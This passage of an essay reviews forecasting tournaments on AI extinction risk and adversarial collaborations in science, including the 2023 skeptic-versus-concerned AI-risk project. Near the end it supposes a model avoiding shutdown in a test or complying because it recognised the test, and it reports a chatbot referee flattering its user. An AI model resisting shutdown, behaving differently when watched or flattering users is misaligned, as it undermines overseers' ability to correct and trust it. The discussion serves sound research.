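The first of these observations also has an innocent explanation. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only after it passes a certain level of ability, in about 20 years, should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The overestimates are better evidence of bias, although people who mostly talk to worried colleagues might make the same mistake honestly.

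Some participants blamed the format. One commented under the institute's announcement that they had often changed their mind in conversation but perhaps never in a slow comment thread, and had wanted to set up calls. Another remembered a team of about a dozen "mostly anonymous usernames" who wrote hasty notes. Feedback often took more than a week, and by then this person had forgotten their own reasoning. Ezra Karger, who led the study, no longer thinks poor engagement explains the result, because he saw very little convergence in the 2023 collaboration either. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that participants in that project spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on AI risk.

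Many participants also left early, including 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts, according to one commenter. The final medians on nuclear extinction still cover 88 superforecasters and 71 experts, so they probably include the last answers of people who had stopped taking part. Anyone who left in July would then count as unpersuaded in October. Dropout can't fully explain the lack of movement, since active participants barely moved either, but it makes the tournament look somewhat less persuasive than it was.

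The forecasts may depend on the format in which people answered. In a public survey that the institute ran alongside the tournament, people gave extinction risks about a million times lower when they answered in odds ("1 in so many") than when they answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought this would affect tournament participants less, because the experts had already formed their views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much weaker effect could be as large as the eightfold gap over AI extinction.

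### Scores for predicting other people's answers

For questions that resolve after 2030, the organisers replaced accuracy scores with reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave their own forecast and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. The closer these predictions were to the groups' actual answers, the higher the score. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock, 2022) argues that tournaments on such risks need measures like this to supplement accuracy scores, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly.

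The scoring rule doesn't penalise people for holding an unpopular belief, provided they know it is unpopular. In that respect it escapes the obvious objection that it rewards conformity. Suppose the superforecasters' median is 0.38%. Someone who believes 25% but predicts that the superforecasters will say 0.38% scores as well as someone who believes 0.38% and makes the same prediction. But the rule doesn't reward a correct belief either. The hope is that people who understand a subject well also understand what others think about it.

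The objection is stronger when readers use the scores to decide whom to trust. High scorers in both groups gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of AI experts gave a 3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for all the AI experts, and a 0.24% chance of extinction, compared with 3%. If their scores reflect better judgement, the experts' medians are too high.

Those top scorers were only five people, and part of the pattern could be automatic. People tend to assume that others think as they do. Suppose everyone's prediction of the group's answer lies a fraction $\lambda$ of the way from the true median $g$ to their own belief $x$, on a logarithmic scale:

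$$\log \hat g = \log g + \lambda(\log x - \log g).$$

The prediction error is then $\lambda\,|\log x - \log g|$, which depends only on how far a person's belief is from the median. With $\lambda = 0.3$ and a median of 0.38%, someone who believes 25% predicts a median of about 1.3%, while someone who believes 0.38% predicts it exactly without any insight into what others think. Karger and colleagues' finding that the most worried participants overestimated other people's forecasts fits this model.

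It doesn't explain everything, because the top fifth of superforecasters weren't simply people in the middle. They put AI extinction at 0.088%, well below their group's median of 0.38%, though there were only 16 of them.

Superforecasters scored higher than the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a small community who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. That familiarity has little to do with AI and does little to qualify them to forecast the end of the century.

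### The first 38 outcomes

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

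But the groups were not equally accurate about AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three tests of language models (mathematics problems, general knowledge and understanding long texts) and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
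| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters expected less than the experts. The four outcomes probably favour the experts by between two and four to one, about as much as a single question would, because all four resulted from language models improving faster than almost anyone expected. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying the ratios between the columns would favour the experts by about 65 to one.

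The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The two groups' tie in overall accuracy partly hides this difference between the fields.

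Individual participants easily beat a sample of the educated public, but not two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so a forecaster could do well by predicting that little would change.

The institute had hoped to use these results to judge whose long-range views to trust, but the correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was significant. There is therefore not much reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% because of their good record on short questions, or the experts' 3% because they forecast AI benchmarks better.

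A stronger correlation was unlikely, because the people most and least concerned about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-range indicators, according to the tournament's report. If two camps make the same predictions for 2024, the events of 2024 can't favour either of them. The 2030 questions may be slightly more informative. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The result will favour the experts by nine to one if he does, but the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one if he doesn't.

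### What moved forecasts without a debate

The tournament closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Later changes in forecasts are easiest to see in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month without making them argue. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes about half of the total variation in the experts' early forecasts to disagreement between people and the other half to each person's own uncertainty.

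LEAP has repeated one question so far, on how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040. Panellists assign probabilities to the levels of a ten-point scale. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of people who took part in both summer 2025 and spring 2026.

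| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |
| Gap between experts and superforecasters | 0.36 | 0.17 | −0.19 |
| Gap between superforecasters and public | 0.32 | 0.64 | +0.32 |

Over nine months the gap between experts and superforecasters narrowed by about half, although nobody had organised a debate between them. Panellists could read the institute's published results, so they had some access to one another's views. Over the same period the gap between superforecasters and the public doubled.

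Events are a likely cause, since AI progress kept exceeding the panel's forecasts. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant solving five of 15 problems, so the jump was less dramatic than it sounds.

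Something similar happened during the spring 2026 survey. It asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a human expert would need. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours and the public's was 3 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

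Larger revisions followed in November 2026. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), whose authors all now expected AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed its development. Previously, even the author with the shortest timeline had put the chance of such AI before 2029 at only 50%. The main evidence for the new forecast was an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. *"I was seriously wrong"* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

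These revisions may well have widened the disagreement about timing. In the spring, the median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and thought this would most likely happen around 2050 if it did. The groups that expected advanced AI soonest have since moved their forecasts even further from 2050. Nobody can say whether LEAP's panellists have made a similar shift until LEAP repeats its question.

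### Earlier AI and higher risk are different changes

All of these revisions concern when powerful AI will arrive or how much it will matter, not how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, and a person can change one view without changing the other. Superforecasters had raised their estimates of AI's impact the most, yet in the spring 2026 survey 70% of them expected its effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public.

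After XPT, participants answered questions that allow a rough test of how much timing matters to the disagreement. When told to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070, superforecasters raised their probability of extinction from AI by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The superforecasters' new estimate was still below the experts' original one. The assumption narrows the gap by about a sixth in log-odds but nearly triples it in percentage points, so agreement about timing would have left most of the dispute in place.

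LEAP asked about the speed of progress in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians for experts:

| AI catastrophe by | If progress to 2030 is slow | If it is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. If $q$ is the probability of rapid progress, and slow progress is the only alternative, someone who holds these medians gives a catastrophe by 2100 a chance of

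$$R = 0.10\,q + 0.02\,(1-q).$$

Increasing $q$ from 25% to 50% raises $R$ from 4% to 6%. Someone fully convinced by the AI Futures Project's new dates would put $R$ at about 10%, still well below the concerned camp's 25% at the start of the 2023 collaboration. The remaining difference is about what rapidly improving AI would do. Forecasters in the LEAP survey agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

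The same survey asked about such smaller disasters, with the threshold at 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Both groups gave even odds that such a disaster, if it happens by 2050, will come by 2035, and a one-in-four chance that it will come by 2031. The experts put the chance of one by 2050 at 62%, which implies about a 15% chance by 2031 and 31% by 2035. Forecasters most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. If LEAP asked this question again, the answers could show a change in risk estimates more directly than answers to a question about AGI.

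Comparing LEAP with XPT does not show whether experts have become less worried, because the two panels consist mostly of different people. LEAP's experts recently gave an AI catastrophe by 2100 a 5% chance, against 12% for XPT's AI experts in 2022, even though forecasters now expect much faster AI progress. But about 42% of XPT's experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has a strong interest in existential risk, and LEAP recruited from a wider range of fields. The difference could therefore be due entirely to who answered.

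Differing definitions of advanced AI complicate comparisons between forecasts as much as the choice of panel does. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* lists three answers that superforecasters gave in 2022: a 50% chance of "advanced AI" by 2060, a 13% chance by 2070 of AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the world as profoundly, and a 3.75% chance by 2070 of a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. A comparison with LEAP's AGI forecast could show a huge revision or almost none, depending on which of these answers is used.

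### Drift as the baseline

LEAP's repeated question provides a baseline for measuring a protocol's effect. A Delphi with the same panellists over the same nine months would have had to narrow the gap between experts and superforecasters by more than 0.19 points to show any effect of its own.

Individual changes also need a baseline. Over the nine months, 15% of participants raised their estimate by more than a point and 11% lowered it by that much. About a quarter of a panel can therefore make a large revision without anyone arguing with them. Some of these participants had reacted to news, and others had probably just used the scale differently the second time. If a quarter of participants change their minds during a protocol, the protocol may have had no effect.

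Drift in opinion can also hide a benefit of the arguments, and XPT had no control group to reveal it. If news in the summer of 2022 was pushing the two groups apart, the arguments may have helped by keeping the gap from widening. The small net change is good evidence that written argument didn't have a large effect, but it can't rule out a modest one.

### One hour with an audience

When two surveys are close together, opinions have little time to drift for unrelated reasons. On 11 March 2026, Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, surveyed an audience just before and just after an event about AI and extinction. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

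*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of the 89 people who completed both surveys. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, if companies went largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it. How much people's answers changed depended on how familiar they already were with the arguments.

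| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The 20% in the last row represents two people, so it is weak evidence about experts. The broader pattern is clearer, with a correlation of −0.38 between familiarity and the change in estimate (p < 0.001). People at different levels of familiarity gave similar estimates when they arrived, but newcomers gave higher ones by the end, so the event had created a gap.

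News can hardly explain a change within about an hour. But Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study, and people who have just heard a case for alarm may feel some pressure to agree with it, even in an anonymous poll. The survey asked about prior familiarity only afterwards, so people shaken by the talk might have decided that they hadn't known much before. There was no later survey to check whether the change lasted.

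Even taken at face value, the result is about persuading newcomers. The people who forecast AI risk in XPT had spent months on the subject by the end, and many of the experts had spent years. They resemble the audiences in the lower half of the table, where at least three-quarters of people gave the same answer before and after the event.

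## Opponents designing a test together: adversarial collaboration in science

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents first agree on what would prove each of them wrong, and then collect the evidence together. The XPT participants argued for months without having to agree on this in advance. Most adversarial collaborations have been in psychology and behavioural economics, where researchers can often answer the question with an experiment within months.

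### From a quarrel to a joint paper

The procedure is older than its name. In the 1980s Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, who both studied motivation at work, had published contradictory results on whether people do better when they help to set their own goals. *It was science at its best*, a retrospective from SIOP, the society for organisational psychologists, describes how they set out to resolve the contradiction.

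1. *State the claims.* Latham held that taking part in setting a goal made no substantial difference to people's commitment or performance. Erez held that people who accepted a goal after discussing it in a group performed better.
2. *Appoint an arbiter.* Edwin Locke, another goal-setting researcher, acted as mediator.
3. *Agree on a test, and on what each result would mean.* Latham and Erez each went through the other's studies, looking for differences in method that might explain the contradiction. They then designed experiments around those differences.
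4. *Run the test.* Much turned out to depend on how the experimenter assigned the goal. Erez had simply told people what it was, whereas Latham had also given them a reason for it. An assigned goal that came with a reason worked about as well as one that people had helped to set.
5. *Publish together, including whatever is still in dispute.* Latham, Erez and Locke published the experiments in 1988.

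Neither side had made a mistake in the laboratory. They had run two different experiments and called them by the same name.

Agreeing on the test can take more work than running it. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, brought together three camps of psychologists. One camp thinks conservatives hold their beliefs more rigidly than liberals, another that the two are about equal, and a third that rigidity is found at both political extremes. The opponents first listed 44 ways in which researchers had measured rigidity. Each member rated every measure separately, and the group dropped any that even one member considered flawed. This left only one measure, how far people change their beliefs when they see evidence. The group also tested its materials on 2,012 people to find political statements that were fair to both sides and sources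 that liberals and conservatives trusted about equally. A moderator who had not published in support of any camp and had no part in the design ran the analyses.

The final studies covered 6,181 Americans. Conservatives were more rigid than liberals by about a twentieth of a standard deviation, so a randomly chosen conservative would be more rigid than a randomly chosen liberal about 51% of the time. The first camp can say that the difference exists, and the second that it is too small to matter. The opponents chose not to set a smallest meaningful difference beforehand, because they regarded interpretation as part of the joint work. They did agree that the effects were too small to support broad claims about ideology and rigidity. But their finding applies to only one of the 44 measures, so someone who prefers another measure can keep their earlier view.

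### Worm, Hilborn and the end of seafood

In 2006 Boris Worm, a marine ecologist at Dalhousie University in Canada, and his colleagues published a paper in *Science* on the loss of ocean biodiversity. They projected that every commercially fished species would collapse by 2048. The date was a side note in the paper, according to Pacific Standard's *Can This Fishery Be Saved?*, but it led the press release and then the headlines. Ray Hilborn, a fisheries scientist at the University of Washington, called the projection "alarmist and unfounded."

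One of his objections was to the data. Worm's team had counted a fishery as collapsed once its catch fell to a tenth of its historic level. But the catch depends on how hard people fish as well as on how many fish there are. If $B$ is the weight of fish available in a year and $u$ the share that people take (the exploitation rate), the catch is

$$C = uB.$$

If managers cut the exploitation rate of a 1,000-tonne stock from 40% to 4%, the annual catch drops from 400 tonnes to 40 and the fishery counts as collapsed, although there are as many fish as before and their numbers will probably grow. Hilborn's side also complained that the projection ignored places such as Australia, where overfishing had been reversed, and that official records had split broad categories such as "sharks" into narrower ones over the years.

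The two men met on a radio programme late in 2006 and found, as Worm says in Dalhousie University's *Détente on the ocean leads to new hope for fisheries* (2009), that they "were actually not that far apart". They decided to look at measurements of abundance region by region, and chose the National Center for Ecological Analysis and Synthesis (NCEAS) in Santa Barbara as neutral ground. The group they convened met between July 2007 and December 2008. According to NCEAS's *Finding common ground in marine conservation and management*, the group planned to develop shared terms and a shared method of analysis, apply them to ecosystems around the world, and identify where disagreement remained.

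*Rebuilding Global Fisheries* (Worm, Hilborn and colleagues, 2009) pooled five kinds of evidence: catch records, scientific assessments of individual stocks, research trawls, data on small-scale fisheries and computer models of ecosystems. The assessments and trawls mattered most because they track the fish in the sea, not just those that people land. The data already existed, but getting permission to use them and putting them into one format took "a massive effort", according to Trevor Branch, one of the researchers (University of Washington, *Scientists compile most comprehensive look at fish stocks*, 2009).

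Some of the results suited Hilborn and others suited Worm. Maximum sustainable yield, in the table, is the largest catch that can continue indefinitely.

| Finding | Result |
|---|---|
| Ecosystems where the exploitation rate had recently fallen | 5 of 10 |
| Ecosystems at or below the rate that gives the maximum sustainable yield | 7 of 10 |
| Ecosystems fished lightly enough to keep collapses below 10% of stocks | 2 of 10 |
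| Assessed stocks smaller than the traditional target | 63% |
| Assessed stocks below that target and still overfished | 35% |
| Assessed stocks that had collapsed by 2007 | 14% |

Worm stopped treating catch data as a sufficient measure of collapse. The joint paper counts a stock as collapsed when its weight falls below a tenth of what it would be without fishing, and it gives no date for the end of seafood. Hilborn, who had complained about a "litany of fisheries disasters", co-authored a paper reporting that most assessed stocks needed rebuilding and that collapses were still increasing. Both sides agreed that managers should treat the maximum sustainable yield as an upper limit instead of a target. This was only partly a concession by the fisheries scientists, since the paper describes it as a growing consensus in their own field.

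They could agree on lighter fishing partly because it reduces the catch so little. In the paper's model of the fish on Georges Bank, off New England, taking from 25% to 60% of the available fish each year gives at least 90% of the maximum catch. Far fewer species collapse at 25% than at 60%, where almost half do. A fisheries scientist who wants food and an ecologist who wants fish in the sea can therefore both support a rate near the bottom of that range.

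Their aims conflict at lower fishing rates. Averaged over the ten ecosystems, the maximum yield came from taking 16% of the fish a year, but keeping collapses below 10% of species meant taking only 4%. Hilborn told Pacific Standard that he could describe this trade-off as a scientist but could not say which side to choose. The group also couldn't explain why Alaska and New Zealand had acted before their stocks were in trouble while other places had not. Worm did not withdraw his warning, and told American public radio that the trend towards more collapses "still persists" (Harris 2009, *Imperiled Fisheries Make A Comeback, Study Shows*).

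The ten ecosystems account for less than a quarter of the world's fisheries by area and catch. Most of the assessed stocks belong to rich countries that manage them closely, so Hilborn's case was likely to look strongest there. For most of the ocean, the joint paper didn't have the data to test either man's view, and the value of catch records remained in dispute. The group's later publications include a 2013 comment, *Does catch reflect abundance?*, but Hilborn's opponent by then was Daniel Pauly, who was not an author of the 2009 paper.

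This procedure was looser than the one Latham and Erez followed. Worm and Hilborn agreed on the kind of data before analysing it, but there is no sign that either wrote down a prediction, and they had a neutral venue instead of an arbiter. They had also discovered much of their common ground on the radio before the work began, so the joint analysis doesn't account for all of the convergence. It probably contributed more to accuracy. Nobody can score the 2048 projection yet, but fishery forecasters can now start from abundance instead of catches, and the group's database of stock assessments is still available.

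### No joint test in biosecurity

The nearest case in biosecurity is the dispute over gain-of-function research, which gives viruses new abilities. In *Gain-of-function experiments* (Duprex, Fouchier and colleagues, 2014), five scientists from both sides separately answer the same questions. They designed no test and didn't commit to what evidence would change their minds, so the article is a debate in print, although a commenter under ES's *Advice on communicating in and around the biosecurity policy* calls it "an adversarial collaboration". Boddie and colleagues' Delphi on biological weapons was an expert survey, and it didn't commit anyone to a test either.

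A joint test might have addressed one question in the debate, how likely a pathogen was to escape from a laboratory. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who opposed the riskiest experiments, cited at least two accidental infections for every 1,000 years of work in American high-containment laboratories, which handle dangerous pathogens. Ron Fouchier, a virologist who had made bird flu spread between mammals, replied that more than a century of research had caused no major outbreak. Elsewhere he estimated that his own facility would have less than one infection in a million years. A critic, Klotz, disputes that figure in NIH's *Combined Public Comments May 2015* (2015), but he and Fouchier agreed that the chance of an escape was the key question.

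One infection in 500 years and one in a million years differ by a factor of 2,000, although the figures describe different laboratories. Fouchier's staff worked with extra precautions, including vaccination against the virus. The two sides could have agreed on which laboratories were comparable to his, what would count as an infection, and how many infections each of them expected. They could then have gone through the records together. If the true rate were one in 500 years, 300 such laboratories would have a 5% chance of getting through five years without an infection, compared with 99.85% at Fouchier's rate. Even a clear result would not have settled how likely an infection is to start a pandemic, or whether the research is worth the risk.

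No such joint count appears to exist. *Zika virus focuses the gain-of-function debate* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2016) describes the main workshop on the subject, in December 2014, as largely a restatement of views already aired. The American government's biosecurity advisers commissioned a report on how to analyse the risks and benefits. The COVID-19 pandemic didn't settle the argument either. Imperiale and Casadevall (2020), in *Rethinking Gain-of-Function Experiments in the Context of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, thought it had supported some arguments of both camps and cast doubt on others.

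The dispute over how that pandemic began hasn't produced a joint test either. An expert panel reviewed the evidence and favoured a natural origin, but *Evidence suggests pandemic came from nature, not a lab, panel says* reports that leading critics were unmoved. The economist Jeffrey Sachs alleged that several panel members had conflicts of interest. Jesse Bloom, a virologist who wanted more investigation of a possible laboratory leak, said the panel had mostly reinterpreted existing evidence. An adversarial collaboration could have answered Sachs's complaint by putting critics on the panel, but it could not have done much about Bloom's, because neither side can obtain the early records in China that might settle the matter.

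### What participants say about changing their minds

For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), Isch, Tetlock and Clark searched in 2022 for every adversarial collaboration that had produced new data. They found 17 that were published or close to publication, starting with Latham and Erez, and one whose members had given up on a joint paper. None of the 17 was about the environment or biosecurity. Isch and colleagues wrote to all 87 people involved, and 29 from 13 projects answered.

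Ten people (about 34%) reported that beliefs had changed, seven (24%) that they hadn't, and twelve (41%) gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. The question was whether "either of you" had changed beliefs, so the ten include people who thought only their opponent had. Nobody said that the results had favoured the other side more than their own, and five people complained that their opponent's beliefs had not changed enough. Isch and colleagues know of no adversarial collaboration in which one side openly admitted a thorough defeat.

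Two-thirds of the people contacted did not reply, including those who had given up on their projects. Everyone who did reply came from a project that was finished or nearly finished. If none of those who did not reply had seen any change of belief, the 34% would fall to 11%. Respondents also relied on memory, sometimes of work done decades earlier, and nobody had recorded the participants' beliefs at the start. The survey is useful evidence of what a successful project feels like, but it is weak evidence of how often such projects succeed.

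Most participants found the work harder than an ordinary project, largely because of long arguments over method, but most also thought the result was better. Serious conflict was rare, and the arbiters may have helped. Some paused heated meetings or moved the two sides into separate email threads, and one analysed the data without knowing which experimental condition was which. Of the 29 participants, 27 would do it again, though nine of those would be selective about the circumstances.

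Several said they had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. One arbiter of several projects had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but thought the results hadn't called for it, because both sides had usually exaggerated. Perhaps many disputes in psychology do end that way, since most effects depend on the circumstances. But that conclusion is also easy for two opponents to accept when they have to sign the same paper. Replication Index's *Scoring Adverserial Collaborations* (2026), a blog post by the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack, is more critical, arguing that these projects don't overcome bias and that the participants often agree only that "more research is needed."

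### AI as organiser and as referee

Schimmack would like AI to declare winners because, he argues, it has no stake in who wins. He had ChatGPT referee his online argument with the biostatistician Erik van Zwet in the style of a football report. The report gave Schimmack a 5–4 victory but left five own goals out of the score. It also addresses him as "you", advises him to stop replying, and ends by assuring him that he has won. A neutral referee would not write this way, and chatbots are known to produce answers that flatter the user. The test would have been fairer if both men had agreed on the instructions and submitted them together.

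Mellers and colleagues used AI for a smaller part of the work. Their dispute was about how people judge the share of minority faces in a display. People tend to overestimate it, and the two camps disagreed about whether they overestimate it even more when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority where the viewer lives. Language models extracted each camp's claims from the published exchange, organised them to show where the camps differed, and drafted experiments. The researchers refined the drafts into two experiments and registered their plans in advance. The experiments varied both the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnic make-up of the participants' communities.

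The extra overestimation turned out to be real. After the two camps saw the new data they had agreed to collect, their confidence in the main hypotheses converged. This is better evidence of a change of mind than Isch and colleagues could collect, because it compares the camps' confidence in particular claims instead of relying on general recollections. It doesn't show that the AI helped, since nobody ran the same collaboration without it. The models' main contribution was probably to save labour by doing some of the sorting and drafting that made the projects in the survey slow to start.

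### The conditions an AI catastrophe would have to meet

In the disputes that made progress, the opponents could get the data (though in the fisheries case that took a lot of work), they didn't have to wait long for an answer, and their claims were precise enough to be proved wrong. Worm's projection for 2048 was precise, but the wait was far too long, so he and Hilborn instead asked how many fish there were and how hard people were fishing, questions that existing measurements could answer. The argument about the pandemic's origin is also precise enough, but it has stalled for lack of data.

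Nobody can collect data on AI catastrophes because none have happened, and forecasts usually run to 2050 or 2100. Opponents can define the event precisely ("more than a tenth of humanity dies"), but neither outcome would refute a 25% forecast.

Narrower claims about existing AI systems can be much easier to test. Opponents could find out in weeks whether a given model will try to avoid being shut down in a specified test, provided the company that owns the model gives them access. They would still need to expect different results, and in XPT the people most and least worried about AI mostly made similar forecasts for the next few years.

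The result would also have to bear on the larger question. Worm and Hilborn both accepted that trawl surveys measure how many fish there are, so neither could easily dismiss an unfavourable survey. People who disagree about AI risk have no such agreement about what a test on today's models shows about the models of 2050. A skeptic could attribute a model's resistance to shutdown to an artificial set-up, and a concerned participant could suspect that a model that complied had recognised the test. Unless they agree beforehand how much each result should change their estimates, both can keep their original estimates whatever the result.

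## Searching for cruxes: adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had eleven "skeptics" and eleven "concerned" participants spend eight weeks looking for events that could happen by 2030 and would change their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. For each event, participants said how likely it was and what their estimate of catastrophe would be if it happened. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives the full account, and Rosenberg's article in *Risk Analysis* is the journal version.

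The catastrophe they were forecasting was either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

### Eleven people on each side

The skeptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all taken part in XPT, where each had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The institute chose them because their written reasons had impressed its staff or other participants. It expected the concerned participants to put the risk above 10%. To find them, it began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

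Most of the discussion took place on an online forum. Every two weeks each participant also had a call with someone from the other camp, in which each summarised the other's view and suggested cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these hour-long calls and stepped in when forum threads turned combative. The skeptics had extra reading on the case for concern, and most attended question sessions with AI-risk experts. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

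The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The organisers turned 33 of them into questions that took about ten minutes each to answer, and asked four more that took about an hour each. For each question, participants estimated the probability that an event would happen and the probability of catastrophe if it did. The researchers then calculated each participant's implied probability of catastrophe if the event did not happen.

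### Who moved, and why

The median changed only slightly in each group, from 0.10% to 0.12% among the skeptics and from 25% to 20% among the concerned. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs.

| First estimate | Last estimate | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 55% | AI might take over without causing extinction |
| 60% | 30% | Greater awareness of AI risk in recent months |
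| 25% | 20% | People were taking the risk more seriously than expected |
| 22.9% | 17.5% | A historical comparison was less bleak than expected |
| 21% | 18% | Regulation in Europe and America looked likelier |
| 4% | 2.4% | None |

Rosenberg and colleagues count three of the six (those who started at 60%, 25% and 21%) as responding to the attention that AI risk was getting after the release of GPT-4. Those three account for 38 of the 55 percentage points by which the group's estimates fell. The person who went from 25% to 20% was also the median participant. If that person had not changed their estimate, the group's median would still have been 25%.

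The participant who began at 65% did credit the project's discussions for their change in forecast. But they had moved ten percentage points of probability from extinction to an AI takeover that leaves people alive. That outcome didn't count as a catastrophe under the definition, though most people wouldn't find the shift reassuring.

Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typo. Their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46% while their median rose, so it isn't clear that they moved towards the other side. In all, 15 of the 22 participants (about 68%) revised their estimates for a reason other than a typo, twice the share of scientists who told Isch and colleagues that an adversarial collaboration had changed beliefs. The number of people who change their minds is evidently a poor measure of whether two camps have converged.

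### Whether the camps understood each other

Some readers of the XPT results suspected that the superforecasters hadn't absorbed the case for AI risk. To check this, the institute asked everyone at the end for the three best arguments on each side. Both camps named much the same arguments for low risk: extinction would require many things to go wrong, killing everyone is hard, and the case for concern is mostly theoretical. They also largely agreed on the best arguments for high risk, including the speed of AI progress, the difficulty of controlling an AI's goals, and the commercial pressure to be careless.

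The executive summary calls this "moderate evidence" against poor engagement as an explanation, while the conclusion calls it "strong evidence". "Moderate" seems right, because the researchers judged for themselves how well the lists matched, and someone can name an argument without grasping why others find it convincing. Some participants also thought the other side still misunderstood them. A harder test would be to mix up the summaries and see whether readers could tell which camp wrote each one.

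The skeptics were thoroughly exposed to the case for concern and barely changed their estimates, which is fairly good evidence that ignorance of it wasn't keeping those estimates low. The concerned participants spent less than half as long on the project, so they may have had less exposure to the skeptics' case.

### How much one answer is worth to one person

The camps may also have disagreed because they expected different things to happen by 2030. If so, learning what happens should bring them together. Testing this required measuring how much each outcome would matter.

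One skeptic stumbled on the basic principle during a call. They said there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards. Then they realised that, if so, their forecast was already too low, and they raised it tenfold. Let $U$ be the catastrophe and $C$ the crux event. A consistent person's present estimate is the weighted average of what they expect to believe later:

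$$P(U) = P(C)\,P(U|C) + (1-P(C))\,P(U|\neg C).$$

A skeptic whose estimate is 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to ever holding an estimate above 1%, because otherwise the average of their possible future estimates would be higher than 0.1%.

The value of information (VOI) measures how far someone expects an answer to move them. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probabilities:

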